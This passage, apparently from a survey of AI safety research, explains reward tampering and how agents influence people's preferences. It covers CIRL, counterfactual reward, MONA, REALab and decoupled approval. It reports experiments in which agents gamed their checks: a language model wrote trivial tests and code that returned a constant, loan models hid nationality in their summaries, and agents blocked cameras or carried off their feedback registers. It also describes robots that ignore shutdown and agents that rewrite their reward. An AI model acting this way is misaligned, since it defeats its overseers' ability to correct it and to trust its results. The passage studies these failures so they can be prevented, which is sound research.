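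The counterfactual agent's success in this row depends on the scoring. If the father's answer were correct, an agent that followed the mother would average 2.25. The experiment shows that an uninfluenceable agent has no incentive to switch from the source its designers chose, but the designers still have to choose the right source.

### Direct learning

Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to build uninfluenceable learning into an agent. In the first, direct learning, the agent maximises the intended reward function itself. That function's parameter, Θ∗, is a hidden fact about the world, and the agent treats whatever people tell it as evidence about Θ∗. The model has no implemented reward function that the agent could alter.

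The best-known version is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from someone's behaviour. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) turns this into a two-player game between a human and a robot. Both receive the reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state and both players' actions. The parameter θ is fixed, and only the human knows it. Because the players share a reward, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn. A robot that sees its owner make coffee every morning should learn to bring the owner coffee, not to want coffee itself. The paper proves that at least one optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ.

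In the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, a direct learner that trusts the user visits them as soon as possible, learns Θ∗ and delivers the diamond. To see why, suppose the agent thinks the user is equally likely to want diamonds and not rocks, or rocks and not diamonds. Without asking, anything it delivers is worth 0 on average. If it first gets a reliable answer, it can deliver what the user wants, for a reward of 1 per step for the diamond or 2 for both rocks. Its expected reward from asking is therefore 1.5 per step. Unlike a TI-ignoring agent, a direct learner would walk to a far corner to get that answer.

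The agent also has no reason to falsify the answer, because an answer that is the same whatever the user wants gives it no information and is worth 0. Everitt and colleagues expect that the agent would not update on an untrustworthy source if the gridworld contained one.

They derive this from a causal influence diagram in which what people tell the agent can affect its reward only through the agent's later actions. The only reason to influence such a variable is to make it more informative, as with the thermometer that an agent reads before setting the heating. The result requires much the same three assumptions about the data that current-reward optimisation makes about the reward function.

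### Counterfactual reward

In the second design, people can still update the reward function, but the agent maximises the one that would have resulted had it followed a fixed safe policy, π_safe. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with an envelope. If the agent is told to maximise the reward function that someone put in an envelope an hour ago, it can't influence that function. If it is told to maximise the function that will be in the envelope in an hour, it can write its own. If it is told to maximise the function that would have been there in an hour had nobody switched it on, it can still write a note, but the note is no evidence of what would have been there otherwise.

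This turns any learning process ρ into an uninfluenceable one. For each environment μ, one works out which histories the safe policy would produce there and which reward functions ρ would then assign:

P(R | η, μ) = Σ P(h | π_safe, μ) P(R | h, ρ).

The right-hand side depends on the environment and the safe policy, and not on what the agent actually does.

In the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, Everitt and colleagues choose a safe policy that goes to the user and stays there. Once the agent has learned how the user responds to visits, it can predict that this policy would have led to a reward function that rewards diamonds. It maximises that function, so it delivers the diamond and gains nothing from the parameter tiles. If it doesn't yet know how the user responds, it has a reason to find out.

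A badly chosen safe policy would lose this benefit. The user waits for the agent to visit, so if the safe policy were standing still, the initial reward function would stay in place and the agent would deliver rocks. The safe policy therefore has to give people the opportunity to make the corrections they want. Carroll and colleagues consider a similar objective that scores each step by the preferences a person would have had by then if the system had done nothing.

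The safe policy doesn't have to perform the task well. Armstrong and O'Rourke apply the method to their concert robot, which hands out wristbands freely so that it can serve more drinks later. Their safe policy checks everyone's identity documents. This would annoy guests and earn a reward of −1, but the robot never has to do it. Its reward for serving a drink now depends on whether the guest would have received a wristband after such a check, meaning whether the guest is old enough. Handing out extra wristbands can't change that, so the robot gives wristbands and drinks only to guests it believes are old enough.

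### Specifying the likelihood

To learn from what people do, a direct learner needs a likelihood, the probability of each possible answer or action given each possible Θ∗. Everitt and colleagues point out that the learner can't get these probabilities from examples, as systems usually can, because it never observes Θ∗ or the intended reward. The designer therefore has to write the likelihood by hand.

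Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show how delicate this is with an example in which a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human first makes two items. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.52, a human working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot, knowing only that θ is above 0.5, would then make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1, the robot infers that the two are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human's own items are worth 0.04 less, but the robot's are worth 3.2 more.

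A person who knows the robot is watching has a reason to act differently from one who is alone. A robot whose likelihood is based on people acting as if alone would conclude from the mixed pair that θ is exactly 0.5. The error is harmless in this case, but it shows that the same action can mean different things depending on the person's strategy. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows more generally that the robot's belief after each action depends on the human's entire policy, because that policy determines the likelihood. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) observes that earlier methods for modelling people's mistakes assumed a fixed policy, which isn't true of someone still learning the task. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) relaxes the assumption that the person's preference is fixed, letting it change between rounds, even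 in response to earlier ones.

Designers often assume that people usually pick actions that serve their goals and make small mistakes at random. That may be reasonable for an undisturbed user, but it poorly describes one the agent has bribed or threatened. Suppose the likelihood makes "I want rocks" nine times as probable from someone who wants rocks as from someone who doesn't. An agent that starts at even odds will become 90% confident that the user wants rocks after hearing it. If a bribe produced the statement, the agent should have learned nothing. If the agent can predict how bribes affect what people say, but its update rule still treats all statements as sincere, it can choose what to believe, which makes the process riggable even though it looks like Bayesian learning.

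*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) analyzes a robot whose reward model may contain an error. The robot chooses between a safe route, which gives the human a reward of 1, and a risky one, which gives 2 − 52θ. The parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky route gives either 2 or −50. The human knows θ and gives an order, from which a correctly built robot can infer θ. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the robot use 2 + 52θ instead. It then values the risky route at 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it takes that route whatever the human orders. The human therefore receives −50 in 5% of all cases, which lowers their expected reward by 2.5. The other cases add at most 1.45, so the human's expected reward is negative whatever orders they give.

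Giving the human a shutdown command doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because the robot treats the command as more evidence about θ. A hard-coded shutdown raises the expected value to 0.9, because the human orders the safe route and shuts down any robot that heads for the risky one. This still fails if the faulty robot can find a path that avoids the places where the command works.

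Carey argues that making a robot uncertain about more things won't reliably allow for such errors. Nobody can compute with every possible world and every possible set of values, so designers will have to use approximations, which can contain errors too. *Human Control* (2023) later proved that a CIRL agent follows shutdown requests under four conditions. The agent must be able to tell from its observations what hidden information guides the person, must control whether it shuts down, and must know everything else the person observes, and the person must not request an unnecessary shutdown. An agent that meets the first condition has little left to learn, so the proof doesn't cover the uncertain agent that the approach was designed around.

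The counterfactual design avoids the hand-written likelihood. The agent can observe the reward function that people install, so it can learn from experience what leads them to update it. It then has to predict what they would have done in a situation that never arose. Everitt and colleagues say this is possible if the causes that determine the reward function work the same way in the real and hypothetical situations. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, treat counterfactual reward as a special case of a broader method, which ignores any effect an action has through some sensitive part of the world. They note that, beyond a single time step, experiments alone can't determine the quantities this method needs. A designer needs extra assumptions, which are easier to justify in a simulation than for real people.

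### Information by force

Both designs leave the agent with an incentive to gather information, which is usually welcome. Everitt and colleagues warn that this incentive could also lead an agent to interrogate the user by force.

In the gridworld, if the user's answer is right with probability q and the agent starts at even odds, the agent expects a reward of 3q − 1.5 per step after asking. That is 1.2 if the answer is 90% reliable and 1.5 if it is fully reliable. Over 1,000 steps, raising reliability from 90% to 100% adds 300 to the expected reward.

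If a user hates interrogation, their intended reward function counts it as a harm, and a direct learner that knew this would take it into account. But the two candidate functions in this calculation cover only rocks and diamonds, so nothing offsets the 300. Someone has to include the harm among the possibilities before the agent starts asking questions. Uninfluenceable learning stops the agent from steering what it learns in a preferred direction, but doesn't restrict how it learns or how fast.

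Removing an agent's incentive to influence users also doesn't prevent it from influencing them as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in a simulated recommender system whose users grow more interested in whatever they see. Removing the incentive to change users' preferences slowed the drift in those preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy. Some drift remained because accurate recommendations still changed what users liked, and even random recommendations caused some drift.

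### Updates that the agent ignores

A direct learner treats a correction as evidence, so it can judge the correction uninformative and carry on as before. This is desirable when the correction is a mistake or a forgery, but the learner may also misjudge a valid correction because the agent's likelihood function is wrong.

The counterfactual agent can ignore an update even when it understands the update perfectly. Suppose the user watches the agent scrape the floor while pushing the diamond and changes the reward function to penalise scratches. Under the safe policy, the agent would have stood next to the user and scratched nothing, so the user would not have made this change. The function the agent maximises therefore doesn't include the penalty. Armstrong and O'Rourke say this method is no use if people want to control the agent through what they do in the actual world.

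That is a serious restriction, since people often find out what they want by watching what a system does. The obvious alternative is for the agent to follow whatever function people entered most recently, but this again gives it a reason to change the function itself. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an agent that reads its reward function from an input terminal. At first the function rewards making paperclips. The agent's best plan is to enter a function that gives 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ at every step, and it does so at the first opportunity. If people guard the terminal, a 1% chance of winning is enough to make fighting them worthwhile.

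Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process which people can modify at run time is almost certainly riggable. For it to be unriggable, the expected result of people's modifications would have to be the same whatever the agent said or did to them. To make a process uninfluenceable, designers therefore have to settle a great deal in advance. Even "ask a parent" needs definitions of "asking" and "parent" that an agent can't reinterpret. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromises that are almost unriggable and easier to specify and modify.

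Everitt and colleagues propose combining uninfluenceable learning with TI-ignoring planning. The agent learns about its reward function and plans for what it may discover, but it plans as if the learning process will never change, so it has no incentive to cause or prevent changes to that process. If the learning goes wrong, people can replace the process with one that always returns the current reward function, which leaves them with a plain TI-ignoring agent.

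## Does a shorter planning horizon remove the incentive?

Changing a reward function often lowers an agent's reward at first and raises it only later. An agent that counted only its next few rewards would then have no reason to make the change, so a designer might shorten the horizon to prevent it. Carroll and colleagues found that earlier researchers disagreed about whether this works. Some recommended short horizons to avoid influence, some gave examples of influence that increases reward within a single step, and a researcher at YouTube suggested that a longer horizon could remove certain incentives. All of them can be right, because the length of the horizon affects influence in three ways.

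### Three effects of the horizon

A short horizon limits what an agent can learn to do. If a kind of influence takes ten steps, an agent trained over five steps can't carry it out during training, so it never learns that the influence increases its reward. An agent trained over ten steps can still do everything that takes five.

The horizon also determines whether influence is worthwhile. The agent can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist in one step, but it benefits from this only if it has at least three steps to collect the reward. The theorem about long horizons covers similar cases in which the change is permanent.

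The third effect works in the opposite direction. Some influence brings immediate reward but does damage later, and an agent with a short horizon doesn't take that damage into account.

Carroll and colleagues combine all three effects in one model. The agent's first choice commits it for the whole run. If it does nothing, it gets a reward of 1 per step. If it influences the person, it gets −10 on each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on. The person's reward function changes only after the second step, so an agent with a horizon of 1 can't change it.

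| Horizon | Total reward with influence | Total reward without influence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 15 | 19 | 15 |
| 16 | 15 | 16 |

Influence is therefore optimal only for horizons from 6 to 15. They also construct a model in which influence is optimal at every odd horizon and no even one. They expect real systems to behave less erratically, but a designer still can't infer how an agent will behave at one horizon from how it behaves at another.

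### Clickbait

The recommender that chooses between news and clickbait gains from influencing the user only in the short run, because clickbait attracts more engagement now but loses the user's trust. Suppose a user who trusts the recommender gives it a reward of 10 for news and 12 for clickbait. One piece of clickbait permanently destroys that trust, after which the user gives a reward of 4 for news and 2 for clickbait.

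With a horizon of 1, the recommender shows clickbait, because 12 is more than 10. With a horizon of 2, it starts with news, because news followed by clickbait earns 22 and clickbait followed by news earns only 16. (The user's reward function changes after the clickbait, so to detect the influence at a horizon of 1, one has to follow the user for one more step.)

The recommender's behavior after that depends on what "horizon" means. If it means the length of an episode, the recommender shows clickbait on the last step of every episode, however long, because no later losses count. If it means how far ahead the recommender looks, and the recommender replans at every step, then one that looks two steps ahead never reaches the last step of its plan, so it always shows news. Over 100 steps it earns 1,000, while one that looks only one step ahead earns 12 + 99 × 4 = 408.

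Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and that the approach worked. But a longer horizon might also let a recommender learn to make its users addicted, because addicting them takes many steps. They leave open whether recommenders now in use learn such strategies.

### Letting an overseer supply the foresight

An agent that optimises only its next reward is called myopic. It can't learn any influence that pays off only through later rewards, but it also can't learn to do useful work that takes planning. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose to put the missing foresight into the reward. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An ordinary agent chooses action aᵢ to maximise the expected value of

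rᵢ + γ rᵢ₊₁ + γ² rᵢ₊₂ + …,

whereas a MONA agent maximises

rᵢᴵ + rᵢᴬ.

The first term is the immediate reward, and the second is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Hudson's corrigibility transformation also rewards a one-step agent with a forecast, but that forecast is the agent's own expected return.

A MONA agent can still learn a long plan if the overseer can see why each step is useful. It has no reason to learn the first step of a plan that only the agent understands, whether the plan is brilliant or harmful. So if the overseer sees no particular benefit in a step that prepares for tampering, the agent has no reason to learn it, even if the overseer doesn't recognise the tampering.

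Theorem 3.1 expresses this in terms of instrumental control incentives. Let sᵢ be the state that follows action aᵢ, and let T be the last step. When an ordinary agent chooses aᵢ, it has a control incentive on the states sᵢ, …, s_T and the rewards rᵢ, …, r_T. A MONA agent has a control incentive on sᵢ, rᵢᴵ and rᵢᴬ, but not on any later state or reward.

The proof applies the path rule for causal influence diagrams. In the ordinary agent's diagram, a path

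aᵢ → sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → … → sⱼ → rⱼ

leads to every later reward rⱼ. In the MONA agent's diagram, the later rewards aren't utility nodes for this decision, so only two paths to utility remain: aᵢ → sᵢ → rᵢᴵ and aᵢ → sᵢ → rᵢᴬ. The arrows from sᵢ to later states are still there. The action can still change those states, but the agent gains nothing by changing them.

In the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, a standard agent with both rocks already in the goal area steps on the diamond tile because it can then fetch the diamond for an extra reward. A MONA agent would get no reward for that step unless the overseer approved of it.

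Farquhar and colleagues also prove that myopic training need not make an agent worse. If the approval equals the expected return from following an optimal policy afterwards, the MONA agent's policy is optimal for the ordinary sum of rewards. If it equals the expected return from following an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert. But when the reward is flawed, the optimal policy in the first case may include tampering, and approval that perfectly predicted the observed reward would reinforce it. Protection against tampering therefore depends on overseers approving of what they actually want.

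### Experiments with MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The code's score was mainly the share of these tests it passed. The tests therefore acted as a reward parameter that the model itself set.

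With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then submitted code that returned its input unchanged. Later in training, its code mostly returned a constant. The MONA model sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, the MONA models scored lower on the training reward but higher on separate, high-quality tests.

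In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the summary alone. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one −1. In the artificial data, cash flow predicted the "correct" decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A model that ignored nationality could therefore average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. MONA models reached about that level. Models with ordinary training exceeded it by hiding nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the experimenters swapped the nationalities, the ordinary models' scores fell sharply and the MONA models' scores hardly changed.

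A monitor penalised summaries that alluded to nationality, but the penalty seems to have made little difference. In one experiment the team accidentally reversed it, rewarding mentions of nationality, and the ordinary models still hid it. The result is good evidence that rewards for later decisions can shape earlier steps, but weaker evidence that monitoring drives models to conceal things.

The third setting was a small gridworld with input tampering. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The designer wants one box in the hole, but an agent that first blocks the camera with a box can deliver two. The MONA agent delivered one box, while agents with long enough horizons learned to block the camera. When an agent that already blocked the camera every time was trained further with MONA, it stopped doing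 so.

The approval in this gridworld came from a policy that already did the task as intended, so the overseer in effect knew the solution. When the experimenters added noise to the approval, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task well, though even with a lot of noise, agents with some horizons performed well without tampering. Without any approval, agents with very short horizons failed to do the task. The coding experiment is more informative about imperfect overseers because its approval did not account for the weakness that the ordinary models exploited.

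A fourth setting, in which two models bid against each other in auctions, gave no clear result. The team expected ordinary training to produce collusion, but the models never settled on it, so the experiment could not test whether MONA prevents collusion.

The main drawback of MONA is that it excludes good strategies that the overseer can't understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be excellent. An overseer would probably not have approved of it. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because people could still detect and correct most reward hacking in them. They developed it for systems whose strategies people can no longer evaluate.

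### Tampering in a single step

Under Theorem 3.1, the agent still has an incentive to control its immediate reward. If a single action can change both the reward function and the reward for that action, a myopic agent has a reason to tamper. Suppose the diamond and both rocks are already in the gridworld's goal area, where together they earn the agent +1 per step under the initial reward function. If stepping on the diamond tile changes the reward function in time to affect that same step's reward, the agent gets +3 immediately.

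*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated 3D world built to study tampering of this kind. All feedback reaches the agent through "registers", physical objects in the world. A typical register is a pair of blocks, and the agent reads the distance between them along one axis. An agent that pushes or carries a block therefore changes its own feedback. Moving one of the blocks corrupts the reading until the next update, and moving the other corrupts it permanently.

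One experiment compared three agents in a room with small apples worth 1 each and a large apple worth 10 behind a locked door. An agent trained on ordinary rewards ignored the apples, went straight to the registers and carried them around. An agent trained to imitate demonstrations collected apples and left the registers alone. The third agent was myopic: at each step it received a score for the long-term value of its action and tried to maximise only that step's score. It collected apples as intended until one of them brought it next to a register, which it then carried off because doing so immediately raised its score. A myopic agent may therefore still tamper with its feedback if it can reach it in one step, even when that feedback already accounts for the future.

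### Decoupled approval

One remedy is to have a supervisor score every action before the agent carries it out. The action then can't affect its own score, but the agent has to wait for the supervisor each time. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) avoid this wait in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. At each step, their agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, a, and asks the supervisor about the other, k. It learns only from the answer about k.

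Let δ(s, k) be the supervisor's true approval of action k in state s. Suppose that tampering adds an amount c(s′) to the feedback, which depends on the state s′ that follows the agent's action but not on the question. The agent then receives

δ(s, k) + c(s′).

A standard agent always asks about the action it takes, so k = a. It learns to choose the action that maximizes the approval δ(s, a) plus the expected corruption the action causes, so a large enough corruption outweighs the approval.

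For example, suppose the supervisor's approval is 1 for collecting an apple and 0 for carrying off a register, and carrying off a register adds 10 to whatever feedback the agent receives. The agent starts by choosing each action half the time.

| Method | Average feedback about the apple | Average feedback about the register |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 10 |
| Decoupled approval | 1 + 5 = 6 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

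Under decoupled approval, the agent takes the register half the time, no matter which action it asks about. The corruption therefore adds 5 to both averages, and the apple's average is still higher by 1.

The general proof concerns policy gradients, a family of methods that adjust a policy's parameters to make well-rewarded actions more probable. The average update is the average of

(δ(s, k) + c(s′)) × ∇ log π(k | s),

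where the last factor is the direction in parameter space that makes k more probable. Because a and k are independent, the part due to corruption equals the average of c(s′) times the average of ∇ log π(k | s). The second average is zero, since the probabilities of all the actions must still add up to 1. The average update is therefore exactly what it would be without tampering, although the corruption can make individual updates much noisier.

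The Q-learning version needs a correction for how often the agent asks about each action. Without it, the agent can end up with a policy that tampers.

In REALab, Uesato and colleagues found that standard agents tampered, while decoupled agents avoided tampering and still did the task well. The approval signal contained no information about tampering, so the agents didn't depend on a supervisor who could recognise it. But the signal was synthetic and accurately reflected long-term consequences, which a human supervisor often can't judge.

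### Approval that the agent has influenced

The proof depends on the assumption that corruption raises the feedback about every action equally, which persuasion usually doesn't do. For example, the agent might persuade the supervisor that carrying off registers is a good idea, so that feedback about registers rises by 10 after each attempt at persuasion while feedback about apples stays the same. If the agent makes the attempt half the time, the average feedback is 1 for apples and 5 for registers, so even decoupled approval reinforces the wrong action. If the agent fixes the feedback at a constant, no method can learn anything from it. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic kinds of corruption violate their assumption.

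In MONA, the approver judges the same action that the agent takes, so the method doesn't protect against an agent that misleads the approver within one step. A chatbot can win approval with a single answer by telling users what they want to hear. In the coding task, the model could also write code that recognises each test and returns the stored answer. Farquhar and colleagues recommend combining MONA with other oversight methods and making each step no larger than an overseer can judge accurately, which they expect to be a strong restriction for very capable systems.

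Approval can still reward manipulation if the overseer bases it on what actually happens instead of on a prediction. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan task by passing each summary to a fixed copy of the model and using the quality of the copy's decision as the approval. The agent being trained again learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, which swayed the fixed model. It could exploit the fixed model's decisions without having to coordinate with its own later ones.

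According to the MONA paper, approval is safest when the overseer bases it on a prediction of how they would finish the task themselves after the agent's action. This limits the agent to plans the overseer could carry out. An overseer who only predicts how useful the action will be can approve of more plans, and the paper suggests this will often be the right choice. Relying on better forecasters brings back some of the danger. Traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality, correctly forecast a high reward and lead the overseer to approve of a summary for reasons the overseer doesn't know. If the overseer waits for the real outcome and scores the action by it, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

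Myopia also doesn't reverse a change in judgement that has already happened. A myopic agent that meets Bob with his original views leaves him alone, because showing him conspiracy theories would earn −100. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, the same agent shows him more theories for a reward of 100, which keeps him one. The agent has no reason to bring this situation about, but it benefits if the situation arises by accident or through someone else's influence. Farquhar and colleagues likewise point out that a MONA agent may stumble into a multi-step hack if the early steps happen to score well by themselves. They think this is much less dangerous than a search for such hacks, but because it can happen, they can't prove that myopic training rules out multi-step hacks.

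### Recommenders that are myopic only in name

A system can choose one item at a time and still optimise over a long horizon. Carroll and colleagues describe recommenders that predict a long-term measure for each candidate, such as how long the user will keep watching during the session, and show the candidate with the highest prediction. YouTube had a system like this in 2016. Picking the highest prediction is less myopic than it looks, because the prediction depends on what the system will recommend later, and the company retrains the predictor on data from the latest version.

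Bob's case illustrates the effect of retraining. Suppose a session has three steps, and the predictor estimates total reward for the rest of the session, with enough data from occasional trials of each action to be accurate. The first version of the system always does nothing. From its data, the predictor estimates 30 for leaving Bob alone at the start and −190 for showing him a conspiracy theory. The second figure is the sum of −100 for the theory, −100 when the system then does nothing for a converted Bob, and 10 once he has recovered. The system therefore leaves him alone.

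In the same data, showing Bob another theory once he is converted earns more than doing nothing. The second version therefore shows theories to converted users, though it still doesn't convert anyone. The company then retrains the predictor on data from this version. Showing Bob a theory at the start now leads to −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, which is more than 30, so the third version converts him. Each version only picks the item with the highest prediction.

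This procedure is a form of policy iteration, a standard reinforcement learning method that alternates between estimating a policy's value and improving the policy. With accurate estimates, it converges to the policy that is optimal over the whole period the measure covers. Carroll and colleagues conclude that such a recommender's effective horizon is the longest horizon of any measure it optimises. They add that the effect may be weaker in practice because real predictors make errors, users and content keep changing, and companies filter and reorder recommendations for variety. They knew of no study that had measured how much weaker.

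## Whose judgement counts when the agent can change a person's preferences?

Changing an agent's horizon can remove some of its reasons to influence people, but the designer must still decide which of a person's judgements the agent should serve. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for junk food. Later, she tells it to ignore those instructions and order fast food. Whichever request the assistant follows, it goes against what Alice wanted when she made the other. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might instead learn to soothe her worries about her health. She would then eat badly and be truly satisfied, though this outcome might have horrified her when she made the first request.

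The dynamic-reward MDP makes this problem precise. Each state of mind θ has its own reward function, R_θ, and θ changes along with the environment according to P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a). A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it maximises

E[R_θ(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R_θ(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H)].

Here, every step is evaluated using the same θ, even steps at which the person has a different one. A model is normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal with respect to every θ that the person could come to have. Bob's case is ambiguous because, by his original views, the system should never show him conspiracy theories, even if he has become a conspiracy theorist, but by his later views it should always show them, even if he has recovered. An ordinary MDP can't be normatively ambiguous because it has only one reward function.

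### Adding the parameter to the state

A designer might try to avoid the problem by making θ part of the state and writing one fixed reward function for the larger state, as with R⁺ in the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld. The usual choice is to score each step by the preferences the person has at that step. This is the real-time objective, under which the agent converts Bob.

Carroll and colleagues prove that, for any way of scoring complete histories, some ordinary MDP has the same optimal policies. The proof puts the whole history into the state and gives no reward until the last step, when the reward is the history's score. A fixed reward function can therefore express any view about whose judgement counts, so using one does not settle which view to adopt.

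The usual choice, real-time reward, can even conflict with a judgement that a person never changes. In another of their examples, a person rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0. After the influence, they rate inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Inaction gets the higher reward at every step under both reward functions, so the model isn't ambiguous. But over ten steps, real-time reward totals 50 for inaction, and 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185 for influencing the person for nine steps and then stopping. The agent gains by making the person rate both actions higher, although the person would object to the influence both before and after it.

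### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. In the table, rₜ(θ) is the reward for step t under the reward function with parameter θ, and sums are over the H steps of a run. P_π and P_noop are probabilities under the agent's policy and the inaction policy, and ξ is the path of the reward parameter.

| Objective | What the agent maximises | Motive | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
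| Real-time | Σ rₜ(θₜ) | The person living through a moment should judge it | The agent gains by moving people into states of mind that give higher ratings |
| Final | Σ rₜ(θ_H) | People judge best in hindsight | The agent can shape the only judge that counts |
| Initial | Σ rₜ(θ₀) | If later changes don't count, the agent should have no reason to cause them | The agent may stop people changing, or push them away from θ₀ |
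| Natural-shifts | Σ P_noop(θₜ = θ) rₜ(θ), over all t and θ | People should be able to change as they would have without the agent | Ignores improvements beyond the natural change, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time | Σ rₜ(θₜ), subject to P_π(ξ) = P_noop(ξ) | With influence ruled out, serving the present person looks safe | Often permits little except inaction |
| Myopic | rₜ(θₜ), one step at a time | An agent that ignores the future won't plan to change it | Immediate influence remains, and the agent is less capable |
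| Privileged | Σ rₜ(θ∗) | One state of mind is the right judge | Someone has to choose θ∗, and pursuing it may still change the person |
| ParetoUD | An outcome at least as good as inaction by every θ, and not improvable for one θ without loss to another | Help should be an improvement by every standard the person could hold | A single dissenting function can block everything except inaction |

Some of these objectives resemble methods already in use, though Carroll and colleagues make several simplifying assumptions to draw the comparison. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way to train chatbots on people's ratings, resembles the final objective. Raters compare finished responses, so they judge each response after reading it has already influenced them. A model can then get higher ratings by flattering them, sounding authoritative or leaving out information.

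The final objective restricts an agent's influence on preferences the least. In Bob's case, it favours conversion even over a single step, because the converted Bob judges that step too and rates it at 100, while an unconverted Bob would rate being left alone at 10. Unlike the real-time agent, an agent with this objective has no initial loss of reward to make up.

Idealized versions of the privileged objective rely on a better judge than the person will ever be. Carroll and colleagues mention "coherent extrapolated volition", which is based on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, and ideal observer theory, which is based on the views of a fully informed and impartial judge. A designer can't put anyone in such a state of mind and ask them, so would have to guess what such a judge would decide.

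### The writer's curse

The initial objective evaluates everything by the person's initial reward function, θ₀, so the agent can't get higher ratings by changing the reward function. But it can still gain by changing the world in ways that happen to change the person.

Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from *Reasons and Persons*, a 1984 book by the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will hate the life.

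Suppose ambitious Derek rates a year as a poet at 10, Derek the poet rates it at −10, and both rate any other year at 0. The agent has to encourage him for a year before he starts writing, so in ten years of encouragement he spends nine as a poet. Those nine years are worth 90 by his initial reward function, so the agent encourages him throughout, but they are worth −90 by the ratings he would give at the time. The loss has no upper limit, because Derek the poet could rate his life at −1,000 a year without affecting the agent's choice.

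The agent gains nothing from the change in Derek's preferences, since it would do just as well under his initial reward function if he kept loving poetry. His preferences change because living the life that function favours turns him against that life, so an objective that ignores preference changes also ignores this harm. The TI-ignoring agent has the same problem. It has no instrumental control incentive on Derek's preferences but would still encourage him to write. Unlike the pure initial-reward agent, it would stop once he had become an unhappy poet, because it acts on his current reward function.

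The table compares the best policies for Bob over ten steps and Derek over ten years, assuming that Derek regains his ambition when the encouragement stops.

| Objective | Bob, starting with his original views | Derek, starting with his ambition |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Shows him the theories | Leaves him alone |
| Final | Shows him the theories | Encourages him for nine years, then stops |
| Initial | Leaves him alone | Encourages him |
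| Natural-shifts | Leaves him alone | Encourages him |
| Myopic | Leaves him alone | Has no preference |
| Constrained real-time | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| ParetoUD | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

Under the final objective, the agent stops in the tenth year so that the ambitious Derek returns in time to judge nine years of poetry that he didn't enjoy. The table omits the privileged objective because its result depends on the choice of θ∗. It gives the same answers as the initial objective if θ∗ is each man's original reward function, and the opposite answer for both men if θ∗ is his later one.

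The natural-shifts objective fails in Derek's case because he would have stayed ambitious without the assistant. It does badly with clickbait for a similar reason. If the user would have kept trusting a recommender that showed only news, the objective scores every recommendation by a trusting user's tastes. With the earlier figures, it scores clickbait at 12 and news at 10 at every step, so the recommender always shows clickbait. But the real user loses trust after the first piece and rates each later one at 2.

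Under the two objectives that make the agent leave both men alone, Diana also stays on her couch, because her case has the same mathematical structure as Bob's. Whether that is a success depends on whether the trainer ought to nudge her.

### Lock-in

An agent may also serve θ₀ by preventing a person from changing, which Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when engineers learn his reward function. The initial-reward agent then shows him conspiracy theories at every step, which keeps him a conspiracy theorist. If he recovers, it converts him again despite his objections. Relearning his reward function periodically wouldn't necessarily help, because while locked in, Bob would ask for more conspiracy theories.

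They also work through a case based on *Overcooked*, a video game in which players cook together. A robot helps a human player, who can put onions into pots or fetch plates to deliver finished soups. The player's reward is the change in the score, plus θ for each onion and 1 − θ for each plate. Doing a task makes the player like it more. Each onion moves θ halfway towards 1, and each plate moves it halfway towards 0.

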